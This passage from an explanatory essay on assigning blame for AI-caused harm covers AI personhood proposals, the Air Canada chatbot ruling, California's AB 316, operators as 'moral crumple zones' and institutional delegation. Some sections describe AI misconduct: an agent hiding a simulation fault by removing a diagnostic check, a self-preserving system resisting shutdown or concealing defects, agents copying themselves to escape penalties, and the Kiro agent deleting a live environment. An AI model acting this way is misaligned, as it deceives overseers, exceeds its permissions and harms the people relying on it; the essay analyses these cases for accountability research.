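List discusses a weakness in the comparison between AI and companies. A company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its members can, and an AI has no members. He replies that some other mechanism could give an AI this ability. Even so, a blamed company has people who may feel ashamed and change its procedures, and it has assets from which to pay. An AI agent has none of this unless someone supplies it.

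List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI asks too much of engineers when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a transfer agreement can fill a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. In the grid case, a contract can oblige the company to pay for whatever the agent does, but whether the company is to blame depends on its own conduct.

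### Personhood as a set of duties

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) set aside the question of what an AI really is and treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers for practical reasons. They think a community can confer parts of the bundle separately. For example, it could make an AI subject to penalties without giving it a vote.

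Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is maritime law. A ship can do great harm while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts allow claims against the ship itself, which doesn't require anyone to believe the ship is conscious. If the owner does not appear, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. A court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

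The most serious objection is that penalizing the AI protects the people behind it. The legal scholar Michael Duffy warned in 2023 that if AI systems became legal persons, those who had profited from developing them might avoid liability. In the grid case, the company could give the agent a fund of $1 million, let the victims sue the agent for their $4 billion, and keep what it had saved on staff. Roman slave owners could limit their liability in a similar way. They could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and were liable only up to its value. Leibo and colleagues use this as one of their precedents and suggest a digital version, in which agents must have registered capital or insurance.

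Leibo and colleagues reply that they want personhood mainly for agents with no identifiable owner, where there is nobody to shield. They add that owners may already escape responsibility by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what their AI did. These replies work for the agent that outlives its owner, but they give no reason to let the grid company avoid responsibility. Companies would also still have a motive to make their agents *look* ownerless.

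Penalties would also have to be hard for an agent to escape. An agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest director closes an indebted company and opens another. Leibo and colleagues suggest permanent identities backed by deposits that an agent forfeits for misconduct, or networks in which an agent's supervisors and peers share the penalty. Either might make an agent a useful defendant. But selling an agent's assets would not show that the agent deserved blame, just as a court that sells a ship to collect a debt is not blaming the ship.

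### Consequences that fall around the system

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls the underlying problem "accountability asymmetry". In his example, an agent is assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, which would hide a real fault. A scientist who knowingly did this would be risking her career, and would know that before she acted. When the agent does it, people investigate afterwards and change the software. The consequences fall on the people and institutions around the system, not on whatever selected the action.

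He distinguishes this from alignment, which is about whether a system behaves well, and from liability, which gives a company a reason to be careful but affects the system only through what the company does with it. The agent's ability to predict consequences doesn't help either. It may predict that a looser tolerance will conceal the fault and choose it anyway, because it has no future of its own to protect.

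Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that AI systems with property would have something to lose, so the threat of losing it could deter them. DeBardeleben accepts that deterrence might work in principle. But he warns that a system that wanted to preserve itself might also resist shutdown or conceal its defects, which would be more dangerous the more power it had. He prefers to put the checks outside the system, so that the process that proposes an action is never the only one that approves and audits it.

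By this argument, a finding against the grid agent would not, by itself, give anyone a reason to act differently next time, whether or not AI is conscious. An AI might still deserve blame, because deterrence is only one purpose of blaming.

### How the law has met the claim that the AI did it

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page on the airline's website said they could not, and the airline refused him a refund.

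According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. News reports often attribute the phrase "a separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but it is the tribunal's. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

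The case provides less support than its fame suggests, because it was a small claim about something a chatbot had told a customer, and nobody presented a developed argument for treating an AI as a person. Its reasoning is still useful because Rivers held the company liable using only the ordinary law of negligence.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing as a defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

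Under AB 316, a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of another person or entity. The grid company could therefore show that the developer had hidden its test results. The plaintiff still has to establish a basis for liability. *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's May 2025 analysis of the bill, rejected an industry group's fear that the bill would impose liability without fault. It described AI systems as tools and said that they "are not responsible actors".

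The final version of AB 316 may achieve less than its supporters hoped. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) quoted another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. Industry groups worried that courts would exclude all evidence about the AI, and the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which evidence defendants could use. A developer now cannot argue that the agent caused the harm on its own, but can argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the harm. These two arguments may be difficult to tell apart in the hardest cases. The analysis also reported no example of a defendant winning with the defence that the law bars.

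### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Weinstock and his colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose an approach, based on medieval animal law, that does not depend on deciding blame. According to Harvard Magazine, it sorts AI systems into four classes by whether they are dangerous and whether anyone is answerable for them.

| Class | Danger | Someone answerable? | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
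| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A New York City chatbot that told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips | The owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that prioritises emergency patients | Closer regulation, with a liable owner |
| Fox | Low | No | An open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed | Mostly tolerated, but a malicious or extremely careless creator may be liable |
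| Wolf | High | No | Agents that earn money and create further agents | Regulators keep them away from anything dangerous |

Weinstock suggests that ownerless, high-risk agents carry digital "dog tags" recording their ownership, permissions and capabilities. If an agent cannot be traced to anyone, he would make the agent itself liable, as a corporation is, and have industry insurance pools or government funds compensate victims.

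The classes are easiest to apply before anything goes wrong. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI ran the agents and, as DeBardeleben recounts, had told them to pursue advanced exploitation. They were closer to a pit bull that got through a fence than to a wolf, though Harvard Magazine presents the break-in as a version of the wolf scenario. An investigator should classify a system by who was in charge of it before it escaped, because otherwise an owner could improve its own legal position by losing control of the system.

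### What an investigator may attribute to the AI

An investigator may name the AI as a cause if records show that its action contributed to the harm. The findings can describe that action in detail, including the task the system was pursuing and any warning in its reasoning trail. For now, the findings should not blame the AI, because current agents' moral understanding is disputed and they can be penalized only through the people who run them.

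In the grid case, the report can say that the agent issued the command and that the blackout followed. It should not say that the agent was 40% to blame, because that would take 40% of the blame away from people and organisations and assign it to something that cannot answer for it. Naming the agent as a cause doesn't excuse anyone. The investigator should still examine who knowingly operated the agent, who authorised its use and who designed it, since List thinks these roles can make people responsible for what an AI does. If nobody seems to be to blame for some of the harm even then, the report should say so rather than blame the agent.

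A fund registered in the agent's name could compensate victims without implying that the agent did wrong. The rule would need revising if an AI met List's conditions and a penalty could affect it without giving it new reasons to hide its faults. Anyone who claims this has happened should have evidence beyond the system's own account of itself.

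## Judging the operator

An investigator who does not blame the AI often considers the operator next. Some operators deserve the blame, but others take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares these operators to the crumple zone of a car. Blaming them protects the machine's reputation, much as the crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash.

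### How control moves while responsibility stays

Aviation is Elish's clearest example. Computers now do most of the flying, but American regulations have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have upheld this. Certification has a similar effect, because regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over when something goes wrong. If the autopilot switches itself off as designed and the pilot then makes a mistake, only the pilot can be said to have failed, because the autopilot met its standard.

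The pilot is also badly placed to take over. Research on human-machine interaction has found that people pay less attention as automation does more, and that their skills fade with disuse. Control therefore returns to the pilot when conditions are unusual and the pilot is out of practice. Engineers call this the handoff problem. According to Elish, Google's driverless-car programme changed direction because its designers decided they could not reasonably solve it.

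Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation because "human error" usually means the operator's error, not the designer's. If the inquiry stops there, a company can retrain or replace the operator without changing the machine. Elish says this can happen without anyone intending it. She does not oppose automation, which has made flying much safer. Her evidence is mainly press coverage and official reports on a few famous accidents, so it shows how blame can be misplaced but not how often it is.

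### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. Backup pipes could not replace that flow because a worker had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier. The reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve opened to release pressure and jammed open, and cooling water drained out.

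The operators in the control room faced many alarms, but none indicated the closed valve. They also had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from an auxiliary tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the core melted, but nobody died as a direct result of the accident.

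Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described problems throughout the plant and recommended better control rooms, but also wrote that "except for human failures" it would have been a minor incident. Elish thinks this explanation leaves out too much. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was giving trouble and had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves to save time and money.

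In a 1999 documentary, a journalist said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. Elish agrees that their actions made the accident worse. This makes their actions a cause, but the operators are to blame only if a competent operator would have read the same instruments differently.

The press and the commission blamed the plant's operators more than the courts did. The main criminal case was against the company that ran the plant, Metropolitan Edison, which pleaded guilty in 1984 to using an inaccurate leak test before the accident.

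### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris ran into ice crystals that blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer stopped preventing moves that could stall the aircraft. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled the nose up, perhaps in panic, and the plane stalled. To recover, they needed to push the nose down.

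The pilots had full manual control and more than four minutes, but the information they received was confusing. The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, but the angle eventually reached 41. The computer rejected such an extreme reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Lowering the nose was the right action, but whenever a pilot did it, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. All 228 people on board died.

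French accident investigators concluded that the frozen sensors had started the chain of events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. They also listed poor feedback from the aircraft and insufficient training among the causes. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned further down in its story that Airbus had recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

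The pilots were dead, so the criminal case concerned the companies. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, according to Airbus's (2026) statement on the later judgment. The case still went to trial, and in April 2023 a court acquitted both Airbus and Air France. It found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

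On 21 May 2026 the appeal court reversed this and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. The Paris Court of Appeal (2026) rejected the defence that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash. It held that Air France's training for this emergency was missing or unsuitable, and that this negligence had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the president of the victims' association said the pilots had been "rehabilitated". Both companies announced appeals to France's highest court, so the convictions may be overturned.

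Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash* reports that the presiding judge said the trial court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted. That is a good reason to hold the companies responsible. But the court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to the same report, and this goes further than the causal chain requires, because any mistake the pilots made would still be a mistake even if the companies had set up the chain of events that led to it.

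Whether the pilots were at fault depends mostly on their training. Elish writes that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, since how to get out of a stall is a fundamental principle of flying. But knowing the principle is different from having practised it at high altitude, at night, with no reliable airspeed and an alarm that made the wrong move seem right. An investigator could reasonably find that the pilots flew badly and that those who trained them deserve most of the blame.

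### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's software did not recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo. Its own automatic braking would probably have stopped it in time, but did not work while Uber's software was driving.

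The safety driver had a clear task and a working brake pedal. Video from inside the car showed her looking down shortly before the impact. It was unclear at first whether she was looking at her phone or at the screen she used to monitor the car. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that she had been looking at her phone and that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

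Tempe's police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The Uber safety driver had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who could not have found the closed valve by looking harder at their instruments. She only had to watch the road, so it was right to find her at fault. But Uber had chosen to run the car without the Volvo's automatic braking and to rely on one person's attention through long, uneventful stretches, and only she faced criminal charges. A correct finding against the operator can still make her a crumple zone, absorbing blame that others share, if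 the inquiry into fault ends with her.

Elish also describes a case in which operators largely escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Technicians saw a message that the machine had not delivered the dose, and their only sign that it had was their patients' complaints of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A crumple zone is more likely to form when the public hears of a disaster before anyone has had time to investigate, which is a good reason to avoid naming an operator as the cause in an early statement.

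### Experiments on blaming the human

*Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (Avery, 2022) reported experiments with people eligible to serve on American juries. One set described an accident with a partly automated car, and the other described a bail decision that a judge made with help from a racially biased algorithm. In both, a decision passed from a machine to a human, and harm followed.

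Participants placed most of the fault on the human, ahead of the machine, its developers and the company responsible for it. They did so even when the handoff left the human little chance of performing well. The pattern was the same whether Avery asked about fault, blame, cause or legal liability. But when one human handed control to another, participants divided the fault equally between them, which counts against the simple explanation that people blame whoever had control last.

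Avery's explanation is that judgements of cause depend partly on judgements of morality. Participants assigned more fault to a person or thing the more they saw it as capable of moral conduct. Most people see little of that capacity in a machine, so they shift its share of the fault to the human. The link between perceived moral capacity and fault is a correlation, so other explanations are possible. Calling the result a bias also assumes that the operators described could not reasonably have done better, which a real jury would have to decide. In a final study, teaching participants about the handoff problem reduced the effect but did not remove it.

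Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, used imaginary crashes in which a car with a primary and a secondary driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. If both drivers made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. If only one did, they blamed that driver more, even if it was the machine, which does not fit a general bias against humans. Neither does the experiment, reviewed in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, in which participants blamed a human and a robot about equally.

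These findings are compatible if people are willing to blame a machine until a human beside it makes a mistake. Operators are then most at risk of being blamed when there is a real error on the record, however small. One precaution is to write up the failures of the system and of those who set it up before the operator's error. But individuals judging a short scenario may reach different conclusions from a jury that has heard weeks of evidence.

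### Five conditions for a fair finding

For an operator, an investigator can break the requirements of control and knowledge down into five conditions.

**Information.** The operator must have been able to tell from what was in front of them that something was wrong and roughly what to do about it. The investigator should reconstruct the screens and alarms as they were at the time and leave out anything people learned later. At Three Mile Island, the instruments pointed the operators towards the wrong action.

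Anyone judging an operator should compare the time available with how long trained people need in practice, not with the interval in a specification. The Air France pilots had over four minutes, but one of them had pulled the nose up within the first few seconds. After that, they were trying to escape a situation they had already misunderstood.

To be held responsible, the operator must have trained for this kind of failure, preferably by practising it. One check is to put several trained operators in a simulator with the same displays. If most of them make the same mistake, it is hard to call the real operator careless for making it. If most of them avoid it, that is weaker evidence against the real operator, because people in a test expect trouble.

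**Power to stop the system.** The operator needs a working control that stops the system, and permission to use it without being punished. An approval button counts as one only if withholding approval stops the action, which it did not do in the grid case.

**Freedom to refuse.** The operator should have understood what they were taking on and been able to decline the role, or insist on safer conditions, without a serious penalty. A person who cannot afford to lose the job is less responsible for being in a badly designed position, but may still be at fault for doing something in it that was easy to avoid.

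An operator who had no way to see the danger, or no way to stop it, should usually not be blamed for the outcome at all. The other three conditions are matters of degree and more often reduce blame than remove it. Operators who created the difficulty themselves are an exception. Someone who skips the training, silences an alarm or watches a phone cannot use the resulting ignorance as an excuse, for the same reason that John could not use having thrown away his booklet as one.

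### Amazon and the Kiro coding agent

A disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, shows how much depends on facts that outsiders may not have. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a *Financial Times* report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that in mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system used by customers. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

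In a statement in February 2026, Amazon said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in the statement that Kiro had deleted anything. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

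This was far from a catastrophe. Though the two accounts differ, they agree that the engineer's permissions were too broad. According to the *Financial Times*, the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the changes didn't need a second person's approval, although that would normally be required. Amazon later made such reviews mandatory for access to live systems.

The phrase "user error" doesn't specify who made the error. A misconfigured role is a mistake by whoever set the permissions, and that may not have been the engineer who used Kiro. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which suggests the engineer may not have known about them either. If another team set up the role, the engineer would be taking the blame for that team's mistake.

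Amazon's comparison with other tools is also weaker than it looks, because it does not rule out the agent's choice as a cause. If the *Financial Times* is right, the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose it, so both were causes. This would hold even if a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same system, which may well be true.

The following facts would help to decide whether the engineer was at fault.

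| Condition | The engineer is more to blame if | The engineer is more of a crumple zone if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Kiro displayed its plan to delete the system and the engineer approved it | The plan never appeared, or looked like a routine request |
| Time | The engineer could have studied the plan before it ran | The deletion began before anyone could review it |
| Training | The company had taught engineers when a live system needs a second reviewer | Such training began only after the outage |
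| Power to stop | The engineer had turned off Kiro's requests for permission | Another team had chosen the permissions and settings |
| Freedom to refuse | The engineer could easily have made the change by hand | Managers expected engineers to let the agent do it |

The row on stopping power may be the most important. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it differently. So either somebody changed this setting or somebody approved the deletion, and a log should record which. Amazon has also said that it added staff training after the incident. This is some evidence that staff had too little training before, although companies also improve training after simple carelessness.

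As for freedom to refuse, Jacobs writes in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that Amazon had reportedly set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools at least once a week. A target like that makes the tools harder to avoid, but it does not force anyone to let an agent change a live system without checking. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey came from a company that sells software for checking code. If the engineer skipped a check that about half of developers sometimes skip, a finding of unusual carelessness is less plausible, and a finding against the company's review process is more plausible.

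Amazon sells AI agents like Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer user error as the explanation. This fits Elish's account of how blame protects a technology, but the explanation could still be true. Amazon's later conduct is more informative than its motive. In March 2026, after outages on its shopping site, Amazon again cited user error but conceded that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. In one of those incidents, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports, citing CNBC, that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI. An investigator would want earlier drafts of such documents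 as well as the final version.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether the engineer was at fault. "User error" is too vague to support a finding against them, but they would bear considerable responsibility if they had read and approved a plan to delete a live system.

### Excusing operators who had real control

The term "crumple zone" describes blame that has gone to the wrong person, so an investigator who uses it has to support that conclusion. People who know the term may start to see crumple zones everywhere. An operator cannot mount a defence merely by showing that the system was complicated, that the company was also at fault, or that the press was quick to judge. Elish herself says it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

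Imagine a night-shift operator at a chemical plant where an AI agent controls the temperature of a reactor. She has practised emergency shutdowns and can trigger one with a button. The agent lets the temperature climb, and a temperature alarm sounds while she still has ten minutes to shut the reactor down. She knows the agent has made this mistake before. But a shutdown would ruin the night's production figures, so she mutes the alarm and hopes the agent will correct itself. The reactor explodes. She had all the control that the five conditions require, and she should not be excused just because the AI set the temperature. Her managers may be to blame too if they rewarded production above safety.

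Excusing people like her would also be dangerous. If operators could always blame the automation, they would have less reason to keep watching it, and companies could more easily treat supervision as a formality. A company might even welcome the excuse, because if the operator is blameless, the company's claim that the malfunction was unforeseeable would go unchallenged.

An operator can also gain reason to distrust a machine as events unfold. The Therac-25 technician who treated the first injured patient had no reason to distrust it, but one who had heard several patients complain of burning would have had some reason to stop using it, even if the screen still reported no dose.

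When an operator had only partial control, the finding should name exactly what they did wrong. The Uber driver was at fault for looking at her phone, but not for the disabled brakes or the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian. Her conviction for endangerment fits what she did wrong reasonably well, because many drivers glance at a phone without hurting anyone, and endangerment concerns the risk a person creates rather than the death that follows. But the conviction came from a plea agreement, so no court had to explain why the crime matched what she had controlled.

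## Judging the institution that gave the authority

In the grid case, the company could have stopped the command that caused the blackout, although the operator could not. The company had turned on automatic execution and could have turned it off on any day before the blackout. A deploying institution usually has this kind of control, and it has more time to decide than anyone in a control room. But an institution is hard to judge because it acts only through its members, and each of them may have a good excuse.

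### How an institution can be at fault when its members are not

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, partly because its procedures can lead it to judgements its members do not share. Suppose the grid company's rules let an AI system act without approval if the system is reliable, if staff can stop it quickly, and if the savings justify the remaining risk. Three directors vote on each condition separately.

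| | Reliable? | Can staff stop it quickly? | Do the savings justify the risk? | Should the system act without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the company turns on automatic execution, although all three directors think it should not. Pettit calls this kind of result a discursive dilemma. Each director may have read the evidence reasonably and voted honestly, but the company had all the evidence, controlled the decision and could have required a final vote on the whole question. Pettit adds that if people could blame only individuals, organisations would have a reason to arrange their work so that no individual was at fault.

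A critic could reply that the directors saw the result and should have objected. That is fair in this example, and real boards seldom vote so mechanically. More often, an institution's knowledge is spread among people who do not talk to each other. A test engineer at the grid company knows that the agent has issued unsafe commands. A shift manager knows that operators no longer read the commands they approve, and someone in personnel knows that the last people able to run the network by hand are about to retire. None of them knows enough to see the danger. The company is at fault if it had no way of bringing these facts together. But before blaming only the company, an investigator should check whether it was somebody's job to create one.

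An institution that delegates a task also keeps some duties. It has to choose a suitable delegate, give it proper instructions and supervise it. A hospital that hires a temporary surgeon, for example, should check her qualifications, tell her which operations she may perform and look into complaints about her. An institution has the same duties when it delegates to an AI agent, and it can breach them without being able to predict the particular harm that follows. Matthias's argument that nobody can predict a learning machine is therefore a weak excuse for an institution that never looked at the test results.

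### Porter's delegation framework

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) accepts that people sometimes can neither control nor foresee what an autonomous system does. She denies that this leaves a responsibility gap, because giving up control is part of delegating. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting does not control which room he picks, but his choice still reflects on her.

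She gives three features of delegation that make its results attributable to the person who delegates, whom she calls the principal. The principal starts the task, the delegate carries it out in the principal's place, and the principal authorises the delegate to do so. Starting something is not enough on its own. Someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder, because the ball was not acting in the organiser's place or with the organiser's authority.

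Porter finds principals at three levels. A user or commander hands over the task, regulators approve the system for that kind of use, and developers set the limits within which it works. What the system does is as attributable to each of them as if they had done it personally. By "attributable" she means only that others may fairly judge them for it. Whether they deserve blame depends on three further tests, and failing any one of them is enough:

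1. They must not have been negligent.
2. Their assessment of the risk must have covered moral matters, such as who would bear the risk and whether those people could refuse it, as well as how likely and how severe the harm was.
3. The purpose of using the system must have been good enough to justify the risk.

The third test is the strictest. One of Porter's examples is Jacinta, whose self-driving car hits a child on the way to the supermarket. The car signals her to take over, but too late for her to do it. She is not clearly negligent, but she is using the car for convenience and enjoyment, and Porter does not count convenience as a moral justification. By this test, Jacinta seems to be to blame.

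This is hard to accept, since people who drive ordinary cars to the supermarket also put pedestrians at risk for their own convenience, and nobody blames a careful driver for an accident she could not avoid. Porter replies that an autonomous system imposes a different kind of risk, because it may behave in ways nobody foresaw when nobody is able to step in. This reply is weak if the car is safer than Jacinta's own driving, but stronger if the system could black out a region. In that case, it seems reasonable to ask whether the grid company gave the agent control to prevent power cuts or to save one shift's wages.

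Porter describes each principal as an individual for simplicity, though she recognises that most work in teams. We therefore need to add something like Pettit and List's account to her framework before we can say that the grid company *itself* failed a test. With that addition, the company fits the first level because it handed over the task. The operator is not a principal, since the command would have run whatever the operator did.

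The framework also gives a moral argument for vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw this rule as a clear case of legal responsibility without moral blame. Tony Honoré defended it by arguing that whoever seeks a gain should accept the cost of the risks that come with it. Porter's view is closer to Honoré's. On her account, an institution that delegates to a machine without a good enough reason is to blame even if it was not negligent, so making it pay is not arbitrary.

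Her argument does not cover an institution that passes all three tests. Such an institution would be liable but not to blame, and only a principle like Honoré's would justify making it pay. Legislators would also have to change the rule, because it requires the wrongdoer to be a legal person, which an AI system is not.

### Four ways an institution goes wrong

An investigator who wants to show that an institution failed as a principal can look for four kinds of failure. Each leaves its own records and has an excuse that the investigator should rule out.

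| Failure | Records that would show it | What might excuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Granting authority on weak evidence | The test reports and legal advice that the approver had, with dates | Someone withheld or falsified the evidence |
| Widening authority after early success | Logs of each new power, compared with the tests done before it | New tests covered the new conditions |
| Removing the people who could check the system | Staff rosters, redundancy plans, the time spent on each review | An equally effective check replaced them |
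| Ignoring alarms | Incident reports, complaints and audits, together with the replies | Someone investigated and had good grounds for dismissing the alarm |

Early success is easy to overrate. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands in its first year without a serious error. If each command carries the same independent risk, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate still extends to about 3 in 10,000, which would mean an average of three serious errors a year at the same volume. (By the rule of three, the upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*.) The grid agent's good year may also have had no major storms, in which case it is little evidence of how the agent behaves during a storm.

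The failures can also hide one another. Few complaints are reassuring only if someone was still in a position to complain. Once a company has dismissed the people who used to catch the agent's mistakes, it receives fewer reports of mistakes, and the system appears to be improving.

### What delegation does to blame and conscience

Delegation may also change how responsible people feel and whom others blame. If managers feel less responsible for what an AI does than for what they do themselves, they may take less care in giving it authority. Outsiders who blame whoever acted last may not hold the institution responsible.

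Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. One player, the dictator, could divide 20 points fairly, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for himself and a second player and one each for two receivers. He could also leave the choice to the second player, who would gain as much as he would from the unfair division. Each point was worth three Swiss francs. A receiver could give up one point to take away up to seven from the other players.

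Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from dictators who chose the unfair division themselves. When the dictator delegated and the second player chose the unfair division, receivers took only 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the second player. Many dictators seem to have anticipated this. When receivers could not punish anyone, 17% of dictators delegated, compared with 56% when receivers could. Dictators also earned more on average by delegating than by choosing either division themselves. In a repeated version, dictators delegated more often as they gained experience, and receivers did not learn to blame them more.

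Dictators avoided less punishment when they delegated to something that cannot be blamed. In another version they could leave the choice to a computerised die with a 40% chance of picking the unfair division. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the dictator, compared with 4.64 when he chose that division himself. Delegating to an AI agent might deflect more punishment than the die did but less than the second player did, since many people are willing to blame machines.

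Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that dictators could shift blame even to an intermediary who had no fair option. The intermediary could only choose between two unfair divisions, yet was punished more than when the dictator chose one directly. An operator whose approval changes nothing is in a similar position. The experiment gives some support to Elish's account of how such people come to be blamed, though her cases involved accidents rather than deliberate unfairness.

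Sharing a decision is different from delegating it. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018), Kirchkamp and Strobel tested 399 people, mostly students, in Jena in 2016. Some participants decided alone whether to take five units of money and leave five for a recipient, or take six and leave one. Others shared the decision with a second person or with a computer, and the selfish division went ahead only if both chose it. Participants knew that the computer made each choice as often as people had in an earlier round.

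People who shared the decision with another person rated their responsibility for the outcome about 14 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who decided alone. Those who shared it with a computer gave almost the same ratings as those with a human partner. Guilt and choices did not differ significantly between the groups. The lower ratings are partly accurate, because a person who needs a partner's agreement has less control over the result.

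The journal version, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), reports that the partner's type had no effect on perceived responsibility. But the abstract of an earlier conference version, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), reported a strong effect, so this study alone doesn't support a firm conclusion.

More recent evidence concerns what people ask AI to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report 13 experiments. In the first two, participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each spot reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

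- About 75% were honest if they had to tell the machine which number to report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest if they trained it by choosing among sets of example reports.
- About 15% were honest if they only set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

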